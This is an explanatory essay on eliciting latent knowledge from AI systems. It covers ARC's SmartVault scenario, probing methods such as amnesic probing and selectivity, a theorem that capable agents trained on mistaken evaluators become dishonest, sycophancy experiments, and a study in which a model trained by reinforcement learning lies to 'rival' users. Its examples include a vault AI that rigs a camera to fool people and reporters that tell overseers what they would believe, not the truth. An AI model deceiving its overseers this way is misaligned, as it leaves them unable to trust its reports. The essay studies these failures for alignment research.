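If $w = (1, 0)$, the vector $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$. Every vector now has the value 0 along $w$, so this classifier can no longer tell them apart. Another classifier might still find the property along a different direction, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new one, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until a new classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of that from always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's last step, which turns a vector into a predicted word.

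Damaging a vector in any way could make the predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. In another test, they gave the deleted property back as an extra input and retrained the last step, to see whether losing that property explained the damage. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. Its accuracy was this high because in this experiment it could see the word it had to predict.

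| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words right afterwards | Words right after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of name | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

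BERT encodes phrase boundaries but apparently doesn't use them. A probe's accuracy at finding them is far above the 59% it would get by always giving the more common answer, but deleting them makes BERT's predictions very slightly better. Coarse parts of speech are the clearest case of information that BERT does use. Deleting them lowers accuracy by 32 points, compared with fewer than 5 for random directions, and restoring them brings accuracy all the way back.

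The largest fall in accuracy, for dependency labels, is the weakest evidence that BERT uses the information. Deleting the labels meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing random directions instead did nearly as much harm. Giving the labels back restored accuracy only to 73.78%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for predicting words. But when they repeated the experiment with the word hidden, as it mostly is during BERT's training, accuracy was 4.67% whether they deleted the labels or random directions. By their own rule, that result is no evidence that BERT uses dependency information.

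How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much harm deleting that property did, although six properties are too few to show much about correlation. The harm also varied greatly between types of word, so a moderate average can include cases of almost total dependence. With the word hidden, deleting the 12 coarse tags cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78.01% to 4.28%, but on nouns only from 42.91% to 34.26%. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

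A finding that the model does not use a property is not conclusive either. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries before its last layer, and with the word hidden, deleting information about where phrases end did the most harm at layer 6. The method also deletes only what a linear classifier can find. When they deleted part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points, so the network had largely rebuilt the property. A deletion may also remove features that merely correlate with the property, which could make an unused property look used. For these reasons, Elazar and colleagues ask readers to be careful with causal interpretations.

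### Known

Christiano and colleagues describe how a breaker could argue that each of ARC's three conditions for a failure holds. A model understands the question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. An answer is unambiguously wrong if it concerns something concrete that people easily understand, and the situation is a central example, not a borderline one. The model most likely knows that its answer is wrong if it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while claiming that the event did not happen.

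Suppose a reporter answers that the diamond is still in the room even though the predictor has forecast a convincing fake. This case meets all three conditions, provided the predictor can also predict how people use the words "diamond" and "still in the room".

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues break this down into seven informal criteria. Here they are applied to a case in which a thief rigs the camera and then takes the diamond, and the reporter denies that anyone has rigged the camera.

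| Criterion | The rigged camera |
|---|---|
| The question is plainly about some fact $Z$ in the world | Whether someone has rigged the camera |
| The two possible answers are very different | "Yes" and "no" |
| $Z$ has observable effects that people roughly understand | A rigged camera can show a room that isn't there |
| The model understands the relevant words, and answers correctly where people can judge $Z$ | It can predict what people say about cameras, and it reports clumsy rigging |
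| The best output depends on $Z$ | After a theft, a rigged camera shows a diamond and a working one shows an empty pedestal |
| Some feature of the model's computation tracks $Z$, and its doing so causes a lower loss | Part of the predictor's state tracks rigging, and its forecasts would be worse otherwise |
| On this input, the same feature gives the output a lower loss than it would have had if the other answer were right | The forecast of a diamond is correct, but would have been wrong if the same theft had happened in front of a working camera |

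The last criterion is sensitive to the exact question. Let $t = 1$ if a thief has taken the diamond and $c = 1$ if the camera has a rigged feed that always shows one, with both 0 otherwise. Then

$$s = \max(1 - t,\; c)$$

is 1 when the screen shows a diamond and 0 when it shows an empty pedestal. In the case that worries ARC, $t$ and $c$ are both 1, so $s$ is 1. Changing $c$ to 0 would change the footage. Changing $t$ to 0 would not, because the whole point of rigging the camera is to make the footage the same whether or not the diamond is there.

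So in this simple model, the forecast for this input depends on the rigging but not on the theft. The case meets the last criterion if the owner asks about the camera, but not if they ask about the diamond. A predictor that has detected the rigging might not even compute where the diamond is. An honest reporter could then reveal the rigging but might have nothing to report about the diamond. This doesn't seriously weaken ARC's argument, since the owner can ask whether the camera shows what is really happening, and Christiano and colleagues don't claim that their criteria are necessary for knowledge. But it does show that a model may use a fact in most cases and still not use it in the case that matters.

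### Standards for belief in a language model

Christiano and colleagues wrote their criteria for imaginary predictors. For actual language models, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for a mechanism inside the model that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

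Accuracy requires a probe's readings to be mostly right on questions with settled answers that the model should be able to answer. We attribute beliefs to a model to explain its success, and true beliefs would explain it. But on settled questions, truth coincides with many other properties, such as "true and believed by most Westerners". Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained on plain statements like "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

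Coherence requires the readings to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can test this without knowing the truth. For example, they don't need to know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd to know that it must be one or the other. Burns and colleagues used a version of coherence to train their probes, but Herrmann and Levinstein and Farquhar and colleagues object that too many things other than belief are coherent.

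Uniformity requires the same way of reading the model to work across subjects, so that a probe developed on cities also works on plants. Without it, researchers could not extend a probe to questions whose answers they don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false statements seemed to differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

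Use requires the model to rely on the representation as a person relies on a belief. Suppose a model is advising someone who wants the cheaper of two record players, priced at \$50 and \$75. A researcher changes the model's activations so that its representation of "75 is bigger than 50" moves towards false. If the model then recommends the \$75 player as the cheaper one, it was probably using that representation.

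Testing whether a model uses a belief is harder than testing whether it uses grammar. If a researcher changes the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" than "are". A change in belief has no single effect on behaviour, because the effect depends on what else the model is doing. A model that tries to inform people and one that tries to deceive them would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things. Herrmann and Levinstein say that nobody yet has comprehensive tests of whether a model uses its beliefs.

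Passing such a test would still not show that the researcher had found the model's own belief. Altering a feature that represents accepted opinion might well change the model's answers too.

These standards differ from ARC's by requiring uniformity. ARC makes no exception for cases that are inconvenient for us, and in the worst case a predictor might record rigging differently in every kind of situation. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept that such a network somehow tracks the truth, but wouldn't find it useful to say it has a representation of truth. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and expect that better tools could reveal it where today's probes find none.

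### A judgement about imaginary cases

ARC's causal criterion resembles the test for use. Both concern what would happen to a model's performance if some part of its computation stopped tracking a fact. Elazar and colleagues investigated this by altering BERT and counting its mistakes, while Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor. The breaker stipulates that the predictor's Bayes net has a node for rigging and that the forecast depends on that node, so the criterion holds by stipulation. Christiano and colleagues say they don't know how to define or test their criteria for an arbitrary case.

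Amnesic probing could not easily replace this judgement with a measurement. It gives an average over many words, whereas ARC's last criterion concerns a single input. It also needs labelled examples to find the directions to delete, and nobody can label examples of flawless rigging. A researcher could use examples of clumsy rigging instead, but would have to assume that the directions found there represent the same thing when the rigging is flawless.

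Christiano and colleagues reply that they don't need a definition yet, because it is clear without one that the human simulator fails. A builder who disagrees about some future case is free to argue that the model didn't know. The team would count it as significant progress if the only remaining counterexamples to a proposal were ones where people could reasonably disagree about whether the model knew. Until they have a definition, they rely on human judgement as the final arbiter. They admit this is unsatisfying, but they don't expect a formal definition before the problem is solved.

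This reply is good for someone who wants to reject proposals, but much less helpful for someone who wants to approve a reporter for a real network. They would have to decide what information the network had in cases where they could not see what had happened, without a breaker to tell them how the network worked inside.

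## Whether correct labels on checkable cases can secure honesty on the rest

Anyone who doubts that BERT encodes parts of speech can have a linguist label a few hundred new sentences and test the probe on them. The same check isn't possible for thefts that leave no visible trace, because nobody can label those cases.

The baseline strategy fails because the human simulator matches every label. The obvious repair is to add labels that the simulator would get wrong, taken from cases where the footage misleads the person watching but somebody knows by other means what happened. Christiano and colleagues consider increasingly ambitious ways to get such labels, and find a counterexample to each even when they assume it works as intended.

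### An operator who labels their own tricks

A trusted person could operate the SmartVault by hand and try to fool the people watching. The operator would then label the footage, since they know what they did.

Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer who sees the same footage and actions thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is working. The observer may be as clever as the operator, but has a much harder search to do. A reporter that predicts the observer's conclusion will give an answer that doesn't match the label, while the direct translator's answer will match it unless the operator has also fooled the predictor.

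The breaker responds with a better simulator. The observer would understand the plan if the operator explained it, so the plan lies within the human model of the world. A reporter could reason in human terms but search more thoroughly than any person, checking all hundred flaws. Perfect inference would take far too much computation, but the reporter only has to match the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts normal-looking footage because it has identified flaw 9, a reporter that searches the human model as well as it can should find flaw 9 too. If the predictor misses the flaw, the direct translator also gets the question wrong. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument has subtleties, but if it holds, the direct translator does no better than the simulator on any of the new labels.

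The two reporters give different answers when the vault's AI uses something that no person understands. For example, it might exploit a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to us. The direct translator would report the tampering, but even the most thorough search of human ideas would miss it. Imagining a human operator behind the plan wouldn't help, because a person who performed those actions would probably have done so by accident, and would have been as surprised by the result as the observer.

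### AI assistants that extend human understanding

If people miss the tampering because they don't know enough about transistors, they could learn more. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. AI assistants might speed this up enough to keep pace with the predictor. The assistants could themselves be untrustworthy, so researchers have proposed ways to train them safely, such as debate and iterated amplification. Roughly, these methods train AI only on tasks that people can split repeatedly until a person can check each piece. With such help, an operator could discover the transistor trick, use it and label the result. A reporter limited to what people understand today would get that case wrong.

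The counterexample concerns the computation needed to acquire knowledge. Gradient descent changes a network in whatever way improves its forecasts, whereas people doing science make changes that they understand. There is no particular reason to expect both to acquire the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second system might take much more computation to train.

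ARC's goal allows only a little more computation than the original model needed. With so little extra computation, people might learn a lot and still lack some of the information the predictor uses. A reporter that made the best possible inferences in the best model of the world people could then understand would match every label. But it would still miss tampering that relied on the information people lacked.

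This counterexample assumes that science is less efficient than gradient descent, which nobody has established. Christiano and colleagues accept that a builder could defeat it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can, though they don't see how the builder would show this. The breaker needs only a possible world where the assumption is true. Someone deploying a real system would want to know whether it holds in their own field, and the answer could differ between camera hardware and proteins.

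### Adopting the best available model

If gradient descent is so good at learning, people could let it choose what they should believe. This is the idea behind imitative generalization. It searches over possible changes $c$ to people's model of the world. For each change, a learned function predicts what forecasts people would make, with AI help, if they adopted it. The search looks for the change that leads to the best forecasts, minus a penalty for changes that people find improbable. One way to write this is

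$$c^* = \arg\max_c \; \big[\log P_H(\text{data} \mid c) + \log P_H(c)\big],$$

where $P_H(\text{data} \mid c)$ is the probability that people would give to the observed data after adopting the change, and $P_H(c)$ is how plausible they find the change beforehand. If this worked, an operator could use the best model that the computation can buy, whether or not science would have found it. The gap between science and gradient descent would close.

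The model that forecasts best may have no node for "diamond" or "robber", though people would hope for a change that taught them about transistors and left the rest of their picture alone. It may also keep those nodes but change what they mean, which is worse if nobody notices. The operator could then forecast the footage very well and have no idea how to say whether the diamond was in the room. ARC calls this an ontology mismatch.

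A mismatch can also arise when an AI describes the world at a higher level than people do. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that makes long-term forecasts from alien principles of sociology, without representing what any individual believes or wants. It should still accurately predict what individuals will say. A reporter asked about someone's real preferences could use those predictions instead of translating the AI's knowledge, and its answers would sound right.

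Christiano and colleagues think people might still make progress. Discovering such a model through science might take tens of thousands of years, but people who already have it can watch it work. They compare this to aliens giving us the code of the simulation we live in, along with the program that turns it into video. We could look for the parts of the code that correspond to tables and people. Finding them would perhaps take only a few years, and the match might then be obvious.

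I think the analogy gives some reason to hope that a correct translation exists, but it doesn't provide a way to train a reporter. Christiano and colleagues want a description of how people would recognise the correct translation for any model they might be given, and they don't have one. Without it, people have to go back to labelling the cases they understand, and a search for a reporter that fits those labels may find a human simulator again.

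### The argument as a theorem

In 2026, researchers formalized the problem without assuming anything about how the system works inside. They used causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with three kinds of node. Chance nodes represent facts about the world, decision nodes represent what an agent does, and utility nodes represent its reward. The agent is any system people train to answer questions, and its policy gives the probability of each answer given each possible observation.

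Suppose an agent reads a piece of code and has to say whether the code is correct. Let $Y$ be whether it is correct, $D$ the agent's answer, $E$ a human engineer's verdict, and $U$ the reward. The agent and the engineer both see the code, and the reward depends on $D$ and $E$.

To separate truthfulness from honesty, the framework needs one diagram for the world as it is, $\mathcal{M}^*$, and another for the world as the agent believes it to be, $\mathcal{M}^A$. The answer $D = y$ is truthful if $Y = y$. It is honest if

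$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat y \mid o) \quad \text{for every } \hat y,$$

where $o$ is everything the agent observes before it answers. In words, an honest answer is the agent's best guess.

Under this definition, an agent that put the chance of a theft at 49% would count as honest if it answered that there had been no theft. That would not satisfy the owner of the SmartVault, who would want to know the agent's estimate.

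Truthful and honest policies coincide when the agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough to have a nearly accurate model of the world. Even when they differ, an agent that earns a reward for each true answer maximises its expected reward by giving its best guess. Rewarding truth would therefore encourage honesty, but people can only reward what they believe to be true. In practice, the agent receives 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's verdict and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's verdict is an evaluation simulator. This generalises ARC's human simulator, because the evaluator could also be a team of people with AI assistants, or another model.

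Suppose first that the evaluator makes mistakes during training. The mistakes are learnable if, for some question and some observation $o$,

$$\arg\max_y \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^*}(E = y \mid o) \;\ne\; \arg\max_y \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^*}(Y = y \mid o),$$

so that the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. For example, the engineer might nearly always overlook one type of bug. When the agent sees code that seems to contain this bug, it may give a 5% chance that the code is correct and a 98% chance that the engineer will call it correct. Answering "correct" then earns 0.98 on average and "incorrect" earns 0.02.

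An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every training situation. The theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer misjudged 3% of all snippets at random, the most likely verdict would still be correct wherever the code made the truth clear.

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues are more relaxed about labelling errors, because a reporter trained on finite data doesn't have to be optimal. If training already favoured the honest reporter for some other reason, a few wrong labels might not change that. For instance, if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, training could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They would penalise an answer only if a person was confident that some alternative was better, and would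 train an AI critic to point out how that person might be mistaken. They would also recheck or discard the few labels that influenced the reporter unusually strongly. All this seems sensible, but it assumes that training on perfect labels would favour honesty.

The other theorem assumes that every label is correct. Suppose the engineer labels only code that is simple enough to judge correctly. The agent's goal could be to give the true answer or to give the engineer's verdict. These always match in training, so the same policies are optimal for both goals. After training, the agent also meets code written to hide subtle faults, some of which would fool the engineer. On that code, the two goals require different answers. If the training strategy may produce any agent that is robustly capable in training, then it may produce the evaluation simulator, which gives the engineer's verdict.

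That is essentially the whole proof. It has the same structure as the SmartVault example, but the agent could be anything, including a language model. The proof also explains why ARC's better labels kept leading to new simulators. The operator, the AI assistants and the adopted model each give the vault a better evaluator, which labels more cases correctly, but the theorem still applies as long as at least one case would fool that evaluator.

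### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that for all the developers know, it might produce any of them. Given this assumption, it follows almost immediately that feedback on behaviour doesn't guarantee an honest system if nothing else favours the honest agent. The theorem doesn't show that such feedback never produces honest systems, or how likely a bad outcome is.

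In real training, gradient descent reaches some solutions much more readily than others, even when they fit the data equally well. If honest answers were reliably easier to reach, as Burns hopes, a network trained only on easy labels might be honest every time, and the theorem would not apply to it. The dispute then depends on which solutions training tends to reach, which can't be determined from the labels alone.

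The theorem also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This rules out ontology mismatch. The assumption makes the negative result more striking, since the evaluation simulator remains possible even when the agent shares all our concepts. But it also means the formal account doesn't yet cover ontology mismatch, the case that worries ARC most. An agent with no variable for "the diamond is in the room" has no probability for it, and therefore no honest answer under the account's definition of honesty.

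Other conditions matter less to the argument. The result about learnable mistakes requires that the agent's answer affect only its reward, which fits a labelling exercise better than a vault whose owner acts on the answers. The framework also assumes, optimistically, that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only because it lacks information.

### Would reading the activations help?

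The theorem covers strategies that learn from behaviour, meaning the agent's answers and rewards. Two agents can give the same answers but compute them differently, so a strategy that looked inside them might be able to prefer the honest one. Christiano and colleagues similarly wrote in 2021 that using information beyond behaviour seems necessary, because many reporters will do well in training and some will behave badly elsewhere.

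The theorem also applies to a probe on activations, with the activations as the observation $o$ and the probe as the reporter. If the training loss depends only on whether the answers match the labels, two probes that give the same answers have the same loss, even if they use different information from the activations. Both ARC's baseline reporter and an ordinary supervised probe for truth are trained this way. Restricting the probe to linear functions breaks the tie by ruling out some reporters, but it could rule out the direct translator as easily as the human simulator, depending on how the network stores the relevant information.

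For correct labels on checkable cases to secure honesty on the rest, training also has to depend on how the reporter reaches its answers. Training might take into account which activations the reporter uses or how much computation it does. The developer then has to know which of these features go with honesty. They could try comparing honest networks with dishonest ones to find out, but first they would have to know which networks were honest on questions that nobody could check.

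The alternative is a theory of what honest reporting looks like inside a network. Interpretability researchers already rely on informal versions of such a theory when they judge one interpretation of a network better than another. Christiano and colleagues observe that a full definition of those judgements could serve as a training loss and would be a plausible solution to the whole problem. The theorem allows for such a solution without showing how to find it.

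### Training across levels of oversight

The method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* leaves the evaluator's mistakes in place and adds a description of the evaluator to each training example. In the SmartVault, one description might be "someone who only watched the footage" and another "the person who operated the vault". The final prompt would describe an ideal evaluator, someone who knew everything that had happened. An agent that simulated this evaluator would give the same answers as an honest agent, provided it used all its knowledge in the simulation.

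The researchers tested the method in two small experiments, neither of which involved hidden events. In one, they trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political writing that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced from four editorial standpoints, two progressive and two conservative. They trained some copies with a description of the standpoint attached to each example, some with a randomly chosen description, and some with none. At test time, they prompted the models for an unbiased perspective, which had never appeared in training.

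On 1,350 new pairs of opposing requests, the copies trained with correct descriptions treated the two sides even-handedly 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.4% for random descriptions and 49.8% for none. The original model, before any of this training, scored 82.0%. Correct descriptions therefore undid part of the damage from the biased data, but not training on that data at all was still better. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relative of the model that wrote the training texts, so the researchers treat the results as only directional.

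The other experiment is closer to the problem of an evaluator who rewards false answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. If the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing, where $s$ measured how much the evaluator liked agreement. If the user was right, the model received at least 1 for agreeing and nothing for disagreeing. During training $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt stated it as a percentage. At test time the prompt stated 0%. These are the averages over nine training runs, with the original model for comparison.

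| Training | Wrongly agreed with the user (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| Random description | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Correct description | 21.6 | 73.8 |

The original model's two figures add up to 100, so the rate of wrong agreement appears to be a share of all answers. About half of the users' sums were wrong, so the original model agreed with almost everything. On average, correct descriptions more than halved the rate of wrong agreement. The model learned to follow the description in six of the nine runs and remained as sycophantic as before in the other three.

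The improvement is real, but the reward made the task much easier than ARC's. Since $s$ averaged 1, a model without the description got the same average reward for agreeing with a wrong sum as for rejecting it. A model with the description could get more reward by rejecting the sum whenever $s$ was below 1, which was true in half of the training examples. At test time it had to continue a pattern from training. In the SmartVault, no evaluator rewards a true answer about flawless tampering, so there is no such pattern to continue. The researchers also knew the correct sums, which let them choose which saved version of each model to keep by testing at $s = 0.25$, a level they had held out of training.

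*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* discusses two objections to the method. One is that people will describe their evaluators imperfectly and the model will learn from the errors. The researchers reply that accurately describing how one gives feedback is easier than giving accurate feedback. This seems right for the SmartVault, where the description "this person saw only the footage" is true and easy to write.

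I am more worried by the objection that the model may not take an imaginary evaluator seriously. It may use each description only as a clue to who is really judging the answers, and then answer as the real evaluator would. If told that its judge knows everything, the model could still infer that the judge is a person with a camera feed, as every judge in training had been. The researchers expect the model to take even hypothetical descriptions seriously to some extent, because a description is often its best information about the evaluator, but they say they are uncertain. Examples from real evaluators can't exclude this behaviour, since a model that discounted impossible evaluators would fit all those examples equally well.

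## Whether selectivity can tell an honest reporter from a human simulator

Linguists already judge probes by selectivity and code length as well as by accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang designed selectivity to expose probes that memorise, so a builder can't rely on it to favour the direct translator when the human simulator fits the labels just as well. The human simulator follows a real regularity instead of memorising, because what people believe about the diamond depends systematically on what they see.

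### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has 1,000 SmartVault cases that people can judge correctly. The diamond is safe in 500, and a thief visibly takes it in the other 500. The researcher compares a direct translator with a human simulator that has the same architecture but different weights. Both answer all 1,000 questions correctly because human belief matches the truth in every case.

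Measuring selectivity requires a control task. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe can memorise a random tag for each word because words recur. Whole scenes don't recur, but the footage comes from 20 rooms, so the researcher gives each room a random answer, "yes" or "no", for every scene filmed there. A new probe with the reporters' architecture learns these answers from the same activations and gets 70% right on new scenes.

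The researcher then runs both reporters on 1,000 later cases. In 50 of these, a thief has taken the diamond after tampering that no person could detect.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 1,000 checkable cases | 100% | 100% |
| Control accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Selectivity | 30 | 30 |
| Accuracy on the 1,000 later cases | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the 50 with undetectable tampering | 100% | 0% |

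The two selectivities are equal because the control score depends on the architecture, the activations and the training procedure, which are the same for both reporters. Selectivity is a score for a kind of probe on a given representation, so it can't rank two solutions that the same kind of probe can reach. Hewitt and Liang don't discuss human simulators, but this follows from their definition of selectivity.

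Averaging over the later cases would hardly help, even if someone could label them. The simulator's selectivity would fall by 5 points, from 30 to 25, which is less than the 5.4-point gap between two layers of ELMo.

Choosing by selectivity can even favour the wrong reporter. Suppose the honest reporter gets a random 4% of all cases wrong. On the checkable cases its accuracy is 96% and its selectivity is 26, both lower than the human simulator's, so a researcher choosing by either number would pick the simulator. Yet the honest reporter would get about 48 of the 50 tampering cases right, and the simulator would get none.

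Some methods that make probes more selective work for a reason that doesn't help tell an honest reporter from a human simulator. Hewitt and Liang tried training on about 10% or 1% of their sentences, reasoning that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary labels. This raised selectivity for parts of speech. But the human simulator's rule, "answer what the footage suggests", is also general, so a reporter could learn it from few examples too.

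### Code length and mutual information

Voita and Titov's online code measures how many bits Alice needs to send Bob a list of labels. In the example, the true labels for the 1,000 checkable cases are identical to the labels based on what people believe, so Alice needs the same number of bits to send either list.

The variational code can distinguish between two particular reporters because it counts the bits needed to describe their weights. It favours the reporter whose weights take fewer bits, which could be either the honest reporter or the human simulator.

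Description length is much more sensitive than accuracy when someone has true labels for the later cases. Suppose each reporter gives a probability of 99% to every answer it chooses. Encoding a correct label then takes 0.0145 bits, and encoding a wrong one takes 6.64. Encoding all 1,000 later labels takes about 15 bits with the direct translator and about 346 with the human simulator, of which 332 go on the 50 tampering cases. Because confident mistakes add so many bits, a 5-point gap in accuracy becomes a ratio of more than 20 to 1 in description length. But the extra evidence comes entirely from the true labels, which ARC assumes nobody has.

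Pimentel and colleagues would ask how much information the activations contain about each property. Suppose the predictor knows about the tampering, and its activations also contain the footage and the actions, which are enough to work out what a person would believe. On the checkable cases, the activations then carry exactly 1 bit about the truth and 1 bit about human belief. On the later cases, they still carry 1 bit about the truth, because the diamond is safe in half of them if 450 of the thefts are visible, and 0.99 bits about human belief, because people say "safe" in 550 cases. The activations contain information about both properties, as the theory predicts for anything that the inputs determine. The advice to use the most accurate probe available doesn't help to choose between the reporters either, because both are perfectly accurate where anyone can check.

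### One probe with two names

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, makes the same argument about a different pair of properties and tests it. In his experiments, a prompt gives a language model a secret bit. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The prompt assigns one letter to 0 and another to 1, and the letters change from trial to trial so a probe can't rely on the letter the model is about to write.

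With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a "truth probe" on these trials produces the same probe as training a "prescribed-answer probe". Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite. He scores probes by AUROC, the chance of correctly ranking a random pair of cases with different labels, much as Canavan and colleagues did. On rival trials, a probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must therefore add up to 1.

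He used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the trained model lied to rivals on every trial he evaluated. At the last layer, probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, which means they ranked nearly every pair backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be decoded from them. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, and he didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so part of the improvement could have come from the extra data.

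Which property a probe picked up depended on more than the labels. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and on these the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Even on the models where the last layer gave reversed answers, ally-trained probes reached 1.000 at some earlier layers. In another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu tested two probes on the same prompt, one trained on ally trials with that prompt and the other on ally trials with a different prompt. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on rival trials the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

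The experiments show that two probes of the same kind can both pass validation perfectly and then give nearly opposite answers. They don't show a probe simulating a person, because the prescribed answer in this game isn't anybody's belief. Jayabahu considers the most important limitation to be that the prompt states the bit, so his probes may be reading a retained copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes trained on both kinds of trial again reached 1.000 in late layers, but no model in that version lied reliably.

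### Could a small probe simulate a person?

A defender of simple probes can reasonably reply that although two reporters with the same architecture get the same selectivity, a small enough architecture may have no room for a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues also raise this possibility. To simulate a person, a reporter must contain the person's whole model of the world and a procedure for drawing inferences from it, whereas to translate, it needs only to encode how the predictor represents each human concept. A linear probe on a vector of 4,000 numbers has 4,001 weights, too few to hold a model of a security guard's reasoning. So if a linear probe gets the checkable cases right, the predictor must have done most of the computation.

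This is correct, and a real advantage of the linguists' approach. But, as Farquhar and colleagues argued, representing people's beliefs as well as the truth would help a model predict human text. A linear probe could then find either one. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports something close to this. A probe that separated statements believed in a given era from ones false for that era was nearly perpendicular to the probe for truth. If a vector contains both directions, limiting the probe to linear functions doesn't exclude either.

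Penalising large weights, which Hewitt and Liang found could make probes more selective, does lead to a single answer in this situation. It may be the wrong one. Suppose one number in the vector is $+\alpha$ when the diamond is safe and $-\alpha$ when it is gone, and another is $+\beta$ when a person would think it safe and $-\beta$ otherwise. A linear probe with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ should output $+1$ for "safe" and $-1$ for "gone". On the checkable cases the two numbers always have the same sign, so every pair of weights with

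$$w_1\alpha + w_2\beta = 1$$

fits perfectly. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is

$$(w_1, w_2) = \frac{(\alpha,\ \beta)}{\alpha^2+\beta^2}.$$

After undetectable tampering, the vector contains $-\alpha$ and $+\beta$, and the probe outputs

$$\frac{\beta^2-\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+\beta^2}.$$

If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, this is 0.6 and the probe outputs "safe", as the person would. If $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, it is −0.6 and the probe outputs "gone". The penalty favours whichever property has the larger activations. This is a toy calculation, but it shows why a probe tends to track the most prominent feature, which may not be the truth.

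ARC's main counterexample is different because the reporter itself simulates the human. Restricting the reporter's size could prevent this, but could also rule out the direct translator, which may have to be large too. ARC's *ELK prize results* considers cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. In such cases, a capacity limit that admits only one of them would admit the human simulator.

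A small probe on the SmartVault's predictor might also match a person's answer about the diamond without simulating the person. To predict the footage, the network has to compute whether the screen will show a diamond and whether the picture will have visible defects. If the screen shows a diamond and nothing looks wrong, a person has nearly everything they need to conclude that the diamond is safe. If the network represents these facts in a simple form, a probe can combine them with a few weights, without modeling how the person thinks. It would then match the person's answer to this question, even though it couldn't match their answers to every question. This shortcut is an extension of Christiano and colleagues' argument, not part of it.

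Larger reporters can fail in more ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes activation verbalisers, which are in effect reporters: networks that answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. A verbaliser may reconstruct the text that the other model was reading and infer an answer from that text instead of analysing the activations. According to the survey, recent studies have found this failure to be severe and prevalent. Like the human simulator, such a verbaliser recovers the inputs and draws its own conclusions from them, though it isn't necessarily imitating a person.

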